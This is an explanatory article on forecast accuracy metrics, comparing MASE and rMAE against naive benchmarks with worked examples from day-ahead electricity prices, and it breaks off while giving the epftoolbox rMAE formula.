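# Forecast errors measured against a naive benchmark: MASE, rMAE and accuracy in volatile periods

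## Forecast errors, price levels and naive forecasts

Forecasters score a model by averaging the gaps between its forecasts and the actual values. For prices, this average is an amount of money, such as 5 euros for a model of electricity prices. Relative error metrics divide that average by the average error of a simple forecast, such as "the same price as a week ago", which gives a number without a unit. The two main relative metrics are the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which takes the simple forecast's error from past data, and the relative mean absolute error (rMAE), which takes it from the same period as the model's own error.

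Suppose a model's average error was 5 euros in a year when electricity cost 40 euros, and 25 euros in a later year when it cost 200. The error grew fivefold in euros but stayed at 12.5% of the price. Neither measure is a safe guide to whether the model got worse, because neither accounts for how hard prices were to forecast in each year.

Most of the examples below come from the day-ahead electricity market. Wholesale buyers and sellers bid for power to be delivered the next day, and an auction around midday sets all 24 hourly prices at once, as Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, describe. Europe's joint auction switched to quarter-hours for deliveries from 1 October 2025, according to a press release from SDAC (2025), the mechanism that couples the national markets, so a day there now has 96 prices. Older research uses the hourly ones. Prices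 are in euros per megawatt-hour ("euros" for short from here on), and they follow a daily rhythm and a weekly one, since people use less power at night and at weekends. They can also fall below zero. When supply outruns demand, often around noon on sunny days, producers pay to have their power taken away. Germany had 242 such hours from January to May 2026, at an average of −28.65 euros, according to a company analysis in ee-news.ch's *1Komma5°: 2026 auf dem Weg zum neuen Rekord bei negativen Strompreisen* (2026). At the other extreme, German prices averaged 558.05 euros on 3 December 2026 and peaked at 994.19, as Enkhardt (2026), in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, reported. (A *Dunkelflaute* is a spell with little wind or sun.)

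### Errors in euros

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* describes it as the unpredictable part of an observation, so the word doesn't imply a mistake. Some forecasters subtract the actual value from the forecast instead, which reverses the sign, but the metrics here ignore the sign.

Write y for the actual price, ŷ for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE) are then:

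MAE = (sum of |y − ŷ|) / n

RMSE = square root of [(sum of (y − ŷ)²) / n]

Here are five hours of invented prices.

| Hour | Actual price | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 44 | 43 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 41 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute errors add up to 10, so the MAE is 2 euros. The squared errors add up to 30, so their average is 6 and the RMSE is the square root of 6, about 2.4 euros. If the price in hour 4 is 90 instead of 50 and the forecasts stay the same, the MAE rises to 10 euros and the RMSE to 19.7. This single price multiplies the MAE by five and the RMSE by about eight, although the other four forecasts are just as accurate as before.

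Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and whether that is desirable depends on what those errors cost. Lago and colleagues argue that in most electricity trading, profits, costs and risks rise in proportion to the error, so absolute errors reflect the users' problem better than squared ones. MASE and rMAE are both based on the MAE, but the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the possible prices, not their mean. Where prices occasionally spike, the median is below the mean, so a model tuned to the MAE will forecast closer to the ordinary price.

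Both metrics are in the units of the data, which makes them misleading for comparing years with different price levels. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a series that averages 2,000 but poor for one that averages 30. Pooling the years doesn't help, because the year with larger errors has more influence on the average. If model A has an MAE of 4 euros in a cheap year and 44 in an expensive one, while model B has 6 and 40, then A averages 24 over both years and B averages 23. B ranks first, even though A's error was a third smaller in the cheap year and B's was only 9% smaller in the expensive one.

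This happened in the M-competition, a contest among forecasting methods on 1,001 series. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports that a Bayesian method was said to have won because it had the lowest RMSE. When the statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the data, he found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings.

### Dividing by the price

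The obvious repair is to express each error as a percentage of the price. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) does this hour by hour and then takes the average:

MAPE = average of |y − ŷ| / |y|

The symmetric version (sMAPE) divides by the midpoint between the sizes of price and forecast:

sMAPE = average of 2 × |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

Both work roughly as intended when prices stay well above zero. The table below applies them to four hours, each with a forecast that is 5 euros too high.

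| Actual price | Forecast | Absolute error | Contribution to MAPE | Contribution to sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 5 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 500% | 143% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | undefined | 200% |
| −10 | −5 | 5 | 50% | 67% |

For a trader with the same volume in each hour, these are four equally large errors, but the MAPE counts the hour at 1 euro fifty times as much as the hour at 50. The hour at zero has no percentage error. Without it, the MAPE is 187%, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the one-euro hour. At −10 euros the formula gives a plausible 50%, but only because it divides by the absolute value of the price; dividing by the price itself would make the size of the error negative.

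The sMAPE avoids the division by zero, but at a price of zero every forecast except zero scores 200%, whether it was 1 cent or 500 euros. The same happens whenever price and forecast have opposite signs, so forecasts of 1 and 300 both score 200% against a price of −10. *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, traces several definitions of the sMAPE that agree for positive numbers but differ below zero. Without absolute values in the denominator, the last row of the table would score −67%, and a forecast of +10 against a price of −10 would give an infinite result. Hyndman could not reproduce with any of these definitions the sMAPE figures published for the M3-competition, a successor to the M-competition.

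The sMAPE as defined above never exceeds 200%, so its mean and variance must be finite. Lago and colleagues use this version, so their further objection that the sMAPE's distribution has an undefined mean and infinite variance can't be right. It is a fair worry about the MAPE, which has no upper limit.

Percentage errors also tend to be smaller for low forecasts. *Error measures* illustrates this with a die. Always forecasting the average roll, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. Selecting electricity models by MAPE likewise favors models that forecast low.

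Zero and near-zero prices affect MAPE more in some markets than in others. In Lago and colleagues' data, Nordic prices from 2013 to 2018 were always positive and rarely near zero, whereas the German data for 2012 to 2017 had more zero and negative prices than any of the other four markets. A difference in MAPE between the two markets could come from those hours alone. The problem also occurs outside electricity markets. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) got infinite and undefined values from monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation and from sales of a lubricant.

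One could instead divide the MAE by the average price of the whole period, as in the 12.5% at the start, so that a few hours with a price of zero don't distort the result. But the average price is still the wrong divisor if the aim is to account for how hard prices were to forecast.

### Price level, volatility and spikes

The *price level* is the average price over a period. *Volatility* is the size of the price movements, measured here as the average change from one price to the next, ignoring sign. A *spike* is an extreme movement that soon reverses. High prices, high volatility and spikes can occur separately, as in the invented series below, although people often treat them as one thing and call it "high prices" or "turbulent markets".

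| Series | Prices | Average price | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and calm | 240, 242, 240, 238, 240, 242, 240, 238 | 240 | 2 |
| Low and volatile | 40, 60, 40, 20, 40, 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Low with a spike | 40, 42, 40, 210, 40, 42, 40, 38 | 61.5 | 50 |

The high, calm series is six times as expensive as the volatile one and moves a tenth as much. A model with an MAE of 5 euros would be off by 2% of the average price in the calm series and by 12.5% in the volatile one, which makes it look far better on the calm series. But repeating the previous price there would give an average error of only 2 euros, so the model is less accurate than a naive forecast on that series.

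The spike series has the largest average change of the three, at 50 euros, but this average is misleading. Five of its seven changes are 2 euros, as in the calm series. The other two, the rise to 210 euros and the fall back, are 170 euros each and make up nearly all of the average. The median change is still 2 euros. A market that moved by 50 euros every hour would have the same average change but would be very different to forecast.

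In real price data, it may take time to tell a spike from the start of a higher price level. The German prices of 3 December 2026 were a spike only if they fell back within days.

### Dividing by the error of a naive forecast

A *naive forecast* repeats the last observed value. Its MAE is the average absolute change from one price to the next, so the last column of the table above shows the naive error of each series.

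A *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the value from one season earlier. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the textbook by Kolassa and colleagues, gives the example of forecasting next Wednesday with "our observation from last Wednesday". The *lag* is the number of steps back to the repeated value. In an hourly series, a lag of 24 gives the same hour yesterday, and a lag of 168 gives the same hour a week ago. The plain naive forecast always trails behind a seasonal pattern. A more basic problem in the day-ahead market is that the auction sets all of tomorrow's prices together, so a forecast of tomorrow's 6 p.m. price cannot use tomorrow's 5 p.m. price, as a one-hour lag would require.

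Lago and colleagues list three benchmarks that avoid this. One repeats the previous day's prices, and another repeats the prices from a week earlier. The third uses the previous day's prices for Tuesday to Friday and the previous week's for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, because Sunday's prices predict Monday's poorly.

The choice of lag can reverse how a model compares with the naive benchmark. On the low and volatile series, a model with an MAE of 5 euros looks very good against the plain naive forecast, with a quarter of its error. But large movements are hard to forecast only to the extent that they don't follow a pattern, and this series repeats every four prices. A seasonal naive forecast with a lag of four would predict every repeated price exactly and beat the model.

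A relative error is the model's absolute error divided by that of the naive forecast. In Armstrong and Collopy's one-observation example, the actual value is 115, the model's forecast was 120 and the naive forecast was 105, so the ratio is 5/10, or 0.50. A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the naive forecast. The ratio is unreliable for single observations because the denominator is zero whenever the naive forecast is exactly right. MASE and rMAE average the errors before dividing, so their denominator is zero only if the naive forecast was right every time.

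Dividing a model's error by the error of a naive forecast, here last week's prices, shows whether the model has kept pace with the market, which the change in price level alone can't show. Suppose the price rises from 40 euros in a cheap year to 200 in an expensive one, and the model's error rises from 5 euros to 25. If the naive error in the cheap year was 10 euros, the ratio was 5/10 = 0.5. If the naive error in the expensive year was 50 euros, the ratio is still 0.5, and the model has kept pace with a harder market. If it was 30, the ratio is 0.83, and the model has lost most of its advantage. If it was 20, the ratio is 1.25, and last week's prices would have been more accurate than the model.

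A ratio doesn't show how good the benchmark was or how much money is involved. Armstrong and Collopy point out that cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 5, so they consider relative measures unsuitable for managers' decisions.

It also matters which period the naive forecast's errors come from. Forecasters fit a model on the *training period* (in-sample data) and score its forecasts on the later *test period* (out-of-sample data). The naive error can come from either one, and the choice makes little difference if the two periods are similar, but with electricity prices they may not be. Lago and colleagues want a test period of at least a year, and use two years themselves, because many studies had tested their models on just four weeks. Such a short period may contain no price spikes, or may happen to suit the model.

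## MASE: dividing by the naive forecast's past error

Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed MASE in 2006, after finding that the usual accuracy measures failed on ordinary data. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, they applied four simple methods, including the naive forecast, to three real series. Two were the stock returns and lubricant sales mentioned earlier. The third, from the M3-competition, has some equal consecutive values, which put a zero in the denominator of ratios of single errors. Of the measures they compared, only MASE gave usable numbers for all three series, and they stressed that such series are common.

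Averaging the errors before dividing avoids most of these zeros, but Hyndman and Koehler pointed out that it requires several forecasts of the same series. A retailer that forecasts the sales of 1,000 products three months ahead has only one error per product, so it has nothing to average. They solved this by taking the naive error from the training period, which usually contains many observations. They advised against every measure used in the M-competition and the M3-competition, and wanted scaled errors to become the standard.

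### The formula

Number the training prices from 1 to T. The naive error and MASE are then:

Naive error = (sum of |y(t) − y(t−1)| for t = 2 to T) / (T − 1)

MASE = MAE in the test period / naive error in the training period

Hyndman and Koehler used this lag of one step. The seasonal form replaces it with a lag of m steps, such as 12 for monthly data:

Seasonal naive error = (sum of |y(t) − y(t−m)| for t = m + 1 to T) / (T − m)

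The sum starts at m + 1 because the first m prices have no earlier price to compare with.

This example uses an invented market with four prices a day. Days 1 and 2 are the training period and day 3 is the test period.

| | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, actual | 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Day 2, actual | 34 | 55 | 42 | 65 |
| Day 3, actual | 42 | 61 | 52 | 73 |
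| Day 3, forecast | 38 | 58 | 45 | 67 |
| Day 3, absolute error | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The model's errors on day 3 add up to 20 euros, so its MAE is 5 euros. Over the two training days, the price changes seven times, by 20, 10, 20, 26, 21, 13 and 23 euros. These changes add up to 133 euros, so the naive error is 133/7, or 19 euros. The MASE is therefore 5/19, or 0.26.

A lag of four compares each price on day 2 with the price at the same time on day 1. The changes are 4, 5, 2 and 5 euros, so the seasonal naive error averages 4 euros and the MASE is 5/4, or 1.25. The same forecasts look excellent with one lag and mediocre with the other, so a MASE is hard to interpret without knowing the lag.

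The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors:

RMSSE = square root of (mean squared error in the test period / mean squared naive error in the training period)

In the example with a lag of four, the mean squared error is 27.5 for the model and 17.5 for the naive forecast. The RMSSE is the square root of their ratio, 1.57, which gives 1.25, the same as the MASE to two decimals. The two metrics differ more when one error is much larger than the others. If the model had missed the evening price by 20 euros instead of 6, the MASE would be 2.1 and the RMSSE 2.6.

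The M5 competition, a 2020 contest in forecasting Walmart's sales, used the RMSSE. Shops sell many products only now and then. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, and a forecast of zero for every day has the lowest expected MAE. *Error measures* warns that MASE has the same flaw because it is a multiple of the MAE. The expected RMSSE is lowest for a forecast of the mean, which is above zero.

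### Why the divisor comes from the training period

The training period ends before the first test forecast, so the forecaster knows the divisor in advance and can scale even a single error. The divisor is also calculated from far more data than a short test period contains. One year of hourly prices gives 8,592 differences between an hour's price and the price a week earlier. The divisor is zero only if the series never changes or, with a seasonal lag, if every season exactly repeats the one before.

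MASE divides the error in every hour by the same number, so an error of 5 euros counts equally whether the price is 1 euro or 500. This removes the MAPE's bias toward low forecasts.

A fixed divisor also helps prevent misleadingly low MASE scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a benchmark for pre-trained forecasting models, tests each model on original and altered series, and divides all the errors by the naive error of the original history. Recalculating the divisor for each altered version would lower the MASE whenever an alteration made the history more volatile, even if the forecasts had not improved. Real price histories can produce the same effect without being altered, as the last part of this section shows.

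### What a MASE below 1 means

Researchers often take a MASE below 1 to mean that the model beat the naive forecast. *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025), a study of weekly death rates in 30 countries, divides by the average change in the training data from the same week a year earlier. It still interprets a value below 1 this way and concludes that all three of its models outperform the naive benchmark. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also describes the training-period divisor correctly but then gives the same interpretation.

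The divisor contains only the naive forecast's past errors, so a MASE below 1 doesn't show that the mortality models beat last year's figures in the test weeks, though they may well have. Checking this requires calculating the naive forecast's errors for those same weeks.

In the example above, the model was clearly more accurate on day 3 than the seasonal naive forecast, even though its MASE with a lag of four was above 1, at 1.25. Repeating day 2's prices on day 3 would have produced errors of 8, 6, 10 and 8 euros, which give an MAE of 8 and a MASE of 2.

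It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a model with a MASE below 1 beat the naive forecast over the same period. With a lag of one, the divisor was 19 euros. A naive forecast made at the end of day 2 would have repeated the last price, 65 euros, for the whole of day 3. Its MAE would have been 12 euros and its MASE 0.63. A model with an MAE of 15 euros would have had a MASE of 0.79, despite being less accurate than the naive forecast.

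Hyndman and Koehler noted that the naive forecast's MASE is 1 by definition only in the training period. They wrote that a MASE of 2 in the M3 data meant the test errors were about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training data.

MASE divides by the naive forecast's one-step error, but the test forecasts may reach much further ahead. Suppose a price follows a random walk, so each change is independent of the ones before and equally likely to be up or down. No method can then beat the naive forecast on average, but its typical error still grows with the square root of the number of steps ahead, so it is twice as large at four steps as at one. Averaged over forecasts from 1 to 12 steps ahead, the naive forecast's MASE is about 2.4, so a model that scored 2 over the same steps would have done well. The MASE is this high even though the market is no harder to forecast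 than before.

Good methods therefore often score above 1. *Error measures* cites 2011 results by Athanasopoulos and colleagues in which competitive methods scored 1.38 on monthly, 1.43 on quarterly and 2.28 on yearly data. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on a new forecasting method, also warns readers to expect values above 1 with a lag of one, because its models forecast many steps at once while the divisor is the error from forecasting each price with the previous one. It recommends comparing methods under the same protocol.

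In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) used the seasonal naive forecast both as the divisor and as one of the methods tested on 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition. Catt explains that the method's own ratio need not equal 1, because the divisor is its error on the training data and the numerator is its error over the following 18 months.

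The results show how far that ratio can be from 1. Catt sorted the series into ten groups by how much their past values revealed about later ones. From the least to the most predictable group, the median MASE fell by 29% for exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent observations more weight, and by 37% for N-BEATS, a neural network. But the seasonal naive forecast's median MASE rose from 0.839 to 1.235.

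Catt attributes the rise to the divisor. Series with a strong, regular seasonal pattern have small seasonal naive errors in training, and dividing by a small number inflates the MASE even if the test errors are modest. As a check, Catt scored the plain naive forecast with the same seasonal divisor and found no such reversal.

Each of Catt's MASE values divides a single error by an average error, and the median of such ratios is usually below 1. For normally distributed errors in an unchanged series, it would be about 0.85, so the figure of 0.839 for the least predictable group doesn't mean that the seasonal naive forecast had improved there.

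Some papers define MASE's divisor as the naive forecast's error in the training period but seem to calculate something else. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) forecasts economic growth in New Zealand. It describes the divisor as an in-sample error and treats any forecast with a MASE below 1 as better than the naive baseline. For goods-producing industries, the MAE of its naive forecast rose from 1.19 percentage points in 2017–2019 to 11.13 in 2020–2022, but the MASE barely moved, from 0.97 to 0.95. The divisor must have grown from about 1.2 to 11.7, which suggests that it was calculated from the same period as the forecasts. If it had stayed near 1.2, the naive forecast's MASE would have been about 9 in 2020–2022.

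If so, their interpretation of the value 1 fits the measure they calculated, but not the one they defined. *Error measures* notes that forecasters often make this substitution and says the resulting measure, which is essentially the rMAE, is defensible but is not MASE.

### How noisy the divisor can be

A short training period can be unusually quiet or turbulent by chance, even if the market's underlying behaviour stays the same. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measured this effect in a simulation. Their main aim was to compare classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google pre-trained on a very large collection of series and released in August 2026. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations for training and 12 more for testing. With 200 series for each combination of process and length, they could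 see how much the divisor varied by chance alone.

They report the variation as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For one monthly process with a yearly pattern, the coefficient was 0.33 with 24 observations, which leave only 12 changes to average at a lag of 12. It fell to 0.09 with 200 observations, which give 188 changes. Independent data would show roughly the same improvement, since sixteen times as many observations reduce the variation to a quarter.

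A coefficient of 0.33 is large enough to change how a result looks. With the same forecasts and errors, a model that scores 1.0 with the average divisor would score 1.49 if the divisor were one standard deviation below average and 0.75 if it were one standard deviation above.

For another monthly process, the coefficient was between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length, so more data didn't help. This is probably because its level, trend and seasonal pattern all drift at random. One simulated series may develop a steep trend, with large changes from year to year, while another stays almost flat. A longer history gives a more precise average for each series, but the averages still differ from one series to another. In the process where more data did help, the yearly changes fluctuate around zero in a stable way, so a long history averages them out.

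Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that the MASE levels for these two processes are imprecise, but that the paired ratios they used to compare methods are much less affected. If model A has an MAE of 6 and model B an MAE of 8 on the same series, a divisor of 5 gives MASE values of 1.2 and 1.6, while a divisor of 10 gives 0.6 and 0.8. A's score is 75% of B's either way, because the divisor cancels. But the difference between the scores is 0.4 with the smaller divisor and 0.2 with the larger one, so series with small divisors have more influence on an average of these differences across many series.

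On a single series, the divisor also doesn't affect tests of whether one model is better than another. The usual method, the Diebold-Mariano test, takes the difference between two models' errors in each period and tests whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance. Dividing all the errors by one constant scales the differences and their spread equally, so the result doesn't change. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports Hyndman and Koehler's recommendation partly because MASE fits this procedure, while various other criteria don't.

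### Calm and volatile periods

A long training period reduces noise in the divisor, but it doesn't help if the market changes afterwards. A precise estimate of the naive forecast's average error in a calm year is still the wrong divisor for a volatile year, at least for judging the model's skill.

Suppose a model's error is always 60% of the naive forecast's error in the same year, so its skill relative to the naive forecast is constant. The market is calm in years 1, 2 and 5 and volatile in years 3 and 4. The table shows the model's MASE with two choices of training period.

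| Year | Naive error | Model's MAE | MASE with the previous year as training period | MASE with year 1 as training period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, calm | 10 | – | – | – |
| 2, calm | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3, volatile | 40 | 24 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 4, volatile | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 5, calm | 10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In year 3, a calm training period precedes a volatile test period, and the MASE rises to 2.4. If the training period moves along with the test period, the MASE returns to 0.6 in year 4, although the model's errors are the same size as in year 3. In year 5, a volatile training period precedes a calm test period, and the MASE drops to 0.15, which makes the model look much better although only the market has changed.

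The reason is that MASE is the product of two ratios:

MASE = (model's test error / naive test error) × (naive test error / naive training error)

The left-hand ratio is the model's skill, which is 0.6 throughout the table. The right-hand ratio is the naive forecast's own MASE, and it shows how much harder or easier the market has become to forecast since the training period. With the previous year as the training period, the right-hand ratio is 4 in year 3 and 0.25 in year 5.

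In year 3, a model would need an error below a quarter of the naive forecast's to score under 1. In year 5, a model with an error of 30 euros would score 0.75, so someone could choose it over the naive forecast even though its error was three times the naive forecast's 10 euros.

The MASE alone doesn't show which of its two components has changed. A value of 2.4 could come from a good model in a market four times harder to forecast, as in year 3, or from a terrible model in a market that hasn't changed. The two components often change together, since a model fitted on calm data may lose skill when prices become volatile.

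With year 1 as the fixed training period, the MASE is the MAE divided by 10, so it quadruples from year 2 to year 3, as the error in euros does. A fixed divisor makes series in different units comparable, but within a single series it doesn't adjust for changes in volatility or the price level after the training period. The MASE can still be useful to someone who cares about the size of the errors. A MASE of 2.4 in year 3 means that the model's errors are, on average, 2.4 times as large as the naive forecast's errors in year 1.

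Longer training periods that mix calm and volatile years give results in between. If years 1 to 3 form the training period for year 4, the naive error is (10 + 10 + 40) / 3, or 20 euros, and the MASE is 1.2. Three analysts could report 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 for the same forecasts. This helps explain why electricity forecasters have objected to MASE and often prefer to divide by the naive error from the test period.

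## rMAE: dividing by the naive forecast's error in the same period

The relative mean absolute error (rMAE) compares a model and a naive forecast on the same prices. Hyndman and Koehler discussed it in the paper that proposed MASE, and Lago and colleagues later urged everyone who tests a new electricity forecasting method to report it. Write y(d, h) for the price on day d in hour h, ŷ(d, h) for the model's forecast and naive(d, h) for the naive forecast. The sums run over every hour of the test period:

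rMAE = (sum of |y(d, h) − ŷ(d, h)|) / (sum of |y(d, h) − naive(d, h)|)

The rMAE is the model's MAE divided by the naive forecast's. Each MAE is a sum of absolute errors divided by the number of hours. That number is the same for both, so it cancels, and dividing one sum by the other gives the same ratio.

In the earlier example with four prices a day, the model's MAE on day 3 was 5 euros, and repeating day 2's prices would have given 8, so the rMAE is 5/8, or 0.63. The same forecasts had a MASE of 1.25, because the naive forecast was off by only 4 euros on average in the training period. An rMAE below 1 means that the model beat the naive forecast in the test period.

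Economists have long used a version with squared errors, Theil's U, which divides the model's RMSE by the naive forecast's. The econometrician Henri Theil also defined another coefficient called U, which always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't involve a naive forecast, so a published U is hard to interpret without its formula. Weather forecasters prefer the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio. An rMAE of 0.63 gives a skill score of 0.37, meaning the model's error was 37% smaller than the naive forecast's. A negative score means the model did worse than the naive forecast. Many skill scores use mean squared errors without taking the root, which makes gains look larger. For example, cutting the mean squared error by 25% cuts the RMSE by only 13%, since the square root of 0.75 is 0.87.

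### Four objections to MASE

Lago and colleagues prefer the rMAE because they see four problems with MASE in electricity markets. One arises when models are trained on different amounts of history. Their linear regression model, LEAR, has versions trained on the past 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days. Suppose the last 56 days were calm, with an average naive error of 5 euros, while the average over all 1,456 days was 10 euros. If the 56-day and 1,456-day versions both had an MAE of 5 euros, their MASE values would be 1.0 and 0.5. Even if the 1,456-day version had an MAE of 8 euros, it would still get the better score, 0.8.

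Rolling training windows cause a similar problem. Many forecasters refit their model every day on the most recent data, so the training period moves through the test period and its naive error changes. Suppose two models make identical errors, averaging 6 euros in a calm first half of the year and 24 in a volatile second half. One model keeps its original training period, which has a naive error of 10 euros, so its average error of 15 euros over the year gives a MASE of 1.5. The other uses a short rolling window, whose naive error is 10 euros in the first half and 40 in the second. Its scaled errors average 0.6 in both halves, so its MASE is 0.6.

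Lago and colleagues also point out that an ensemble may have no training period of its own. Their LEAR ensemble averages the forecasts of the four versions above, and it isn't clear whether its divisor should come from 56 days, 1,456 days or a length in between.

These three problems disappear if all the models share one fixed divisor, such as the naive error over the 1,456 days before the test period. The definition of MASE allows this, and Hyndman and Koehler divided the errors of all four of their methods on a series by the same number. The divisor measures how hard the series was to forecast in the past, and it needn't be calculated from the data any model was trained on. Lago and colleagues also rely on a shared divisor when they remark that MASE ranks models in the same order as the MAE, which would be false if each model had its own divisor, as in their objection.

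Their remaining objection, about spikes, applies even with a shared divisor. If the training period contains spikes and the test period doesn't, the MASE will be lower than in the reverse case. In the five-year table in the MASE section, the model's skill is constant, but its MASE ranges from 0.15 to 2.40. Its rMAE is 0.60 in all four test years.

The case for the rMAE rests on this one objection, which is serious in electricity markets. Lago and colleagues claim only that the rMAE mitigates the problem. They are right to be cautious, because spikes and calm spells may affect the model and the naive forecast differently.

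The rMAE also gives up some of MASE's advantages. Nobody knows the divisor until the test period is over, and a short test period makes it noisy. The rMAE doesn't suit the retailer with only one forecast per product. Small samples are less of a problem with hourly electricity prices, since a one-year test period contains 8,760 prices.

### Choosing a model and comparing markets

Within one test period, the rMAE ranks models in the same order as the MAE, because it divides each model's MAE by the same positive number, the naive forecast's MAE. Using a different naive forecast changes the rMAE values but not the ranking.

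The rMAE therefore adds nothing to the MAE when choosing between models on one set of test prices. Lago and colleagues report that the MAE, rMAE and sMAPE all gave the same best model in every market, but the MAE and rMAE always give the same ranking. The sMAPE can give a different one, as it did in Germany, where it was lower for a neural network with an MAE of 3.605 euros than for one with an MAE of 3.601 euros. Both networks have an rMAE of 0.395, so rounding the ratio can hide a difference that the MAE shows.

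The rMAE is useful when the test prices differ. The table below gives Lago and colleagues' results for their most accurate method, an average of four neural networks, over two years in each of five markets. One of these, PJM, is in the eastern United States and has prices in dollars. Each naive error in the table is the MAE divided by the rMAE.

| Market | Model's MAE | Naive error | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
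| Nordic countries | 1.67 | 4.1 | 0.403 |
| PJM | 2.78 | 6.3 | 0.439 |
| Germany | 3.44 | 9.1 | 0.377 |
| France | 3.91 | 7.3 | 0.533 |
| Belgium | 5.82 | 10.2 | 0.573 |

The model's error in euros was twice as large in Germany as in the Nordic countries. But the naive forecast, which reuses last week's prices, was also much less accurate in Germany. The model's error was 62% lower than the naive error in Germany and 60% lower in the Nordic market. France's MAE was similar to Germany's, but the model's error there was only 47% lower than the naive error.

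In a more recent comparison, *Electricity Price Forecasting*, El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) tested 18 models on the German and Spanish markets from January 2023 to January 2025. All 18 had a smaller MAE in Spain, but 17 had a smaller rMAE in Germany. The order reversed because the naive error was larger in Germany, at about 36.5 euros compared with 31 in Spain, so German prices were harder to forecast by this standard. The exception was LEAR, with an rMAE of 44% in Germany and 43% in Spain.

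A lower ratio can come from a better model or from a worse naive forecast. For example, last week's price contains no information about tomorrow's wind, so a model with good wind forecasts can beat the naive forecast more easily in a market with many wind farms.

### Which naive forecast?

Lago and colleagues' three naive forecasts for day-ahead prices are yesterday's price, last week's price and a mixture of the two. The mixed forecast uses last week's price for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and yesterday's price for the other days. The table compares the three forecasts in an invented market with one price a day. The last column gives the average error over the week.

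| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the previous week | 50 | 52 | 51 | 48 | 46 | 39 | 29 | |
| Price in the test week | 60 | 63 | 61 | 58 | 60 | 45 | 38 | |
| Error of yesterday's price | 31 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| Error of last week's price | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Error of the mixed forecast | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

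Yesterday's price works well in the middle of the week but fails on Monday, when it repeats a cheap Sunday, and on Saturday, when it repeats a working day. Last week's price avoids these two mistakes but is about 10 euros too low every day because prices have risen across the market. The mixed forecast uses each where it works better and has about half the error of either.

A model with an MAE of 4 euros has an rMAE of 0.44 against yesterday's price, 0.40 against last week's and 0.80 against the mixed forecast. For a model with an MAE of 6 euros, the values are 0.67, 0.60 and 1.20. The first model has the lower rMAE each time, as the proof requires. But the second model is more accurate than the first two naive forecasts and less accurate than the mixed one, so whether it counts as better than naive depends on which naive forecast is used.

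Lago and colleagues chose last week's price because it captures the weekly pattern, unlike yesterday's price, and is easier to compute than the mixed forecast. They add that the choice doesn't affect the ranking of the models, which is true but supports all three naive forecasts equally. The mixed forecast is also easy to compute, since the only extra thing it needs is a calendar. Anyone who wants to know how good a model is, and not just which model is best, has reason to prefer the more accurate naive forecast.

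The choice of naive forecast can change rMAE substantially. In the *rMAE* documentation for epftoolbox, Lago and colleagues' free Python library, the neural network ensemble for the Nordic market has an rMAE of 0.403 against last week's price and 0.527 against the mixed forecast. The naive error is 4.1 euros with last week's price and 3.2 euros with the mixed forecast. One analyst could report that the ensemble removed 60% of the naive error, and another could report 47% for the same forecasts.

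Published ratios that use different naive forecasts therefore can't be compared. El Mahtout and Ziel used the mixed forecast and got an rMAE of 0.38 in Germany for a neural network from the same library. Lago and colleagues used last week's price and got values between 0.395 and 0.413 for their individual networks there in an earlier period. These similar figures don't show that the networks performed equally well in the two periods. There is also no fixed rate for converting one ratio into the other. Switching from last week's price to the mixed forecast multiplies the ratio by 1.31 in the Nordic data and by 2 in the invented week.

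### The formula in the paper and in the software

Two people who both report "rMAE against last week's price" may still have calculated slightly different things. In Lago and colleagues' paper, the sum in the divisor covers every day of the test period, so the naive forecast for the first week needs prices from the week before. The documentation of epftoolbox gives a formula that uses test prices only. With N prices in the test period and a lag of m, its divisor is:

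Naive error = (sum of |y(i) − y(i−m)| for i = m + 1 to N) / (N − m)

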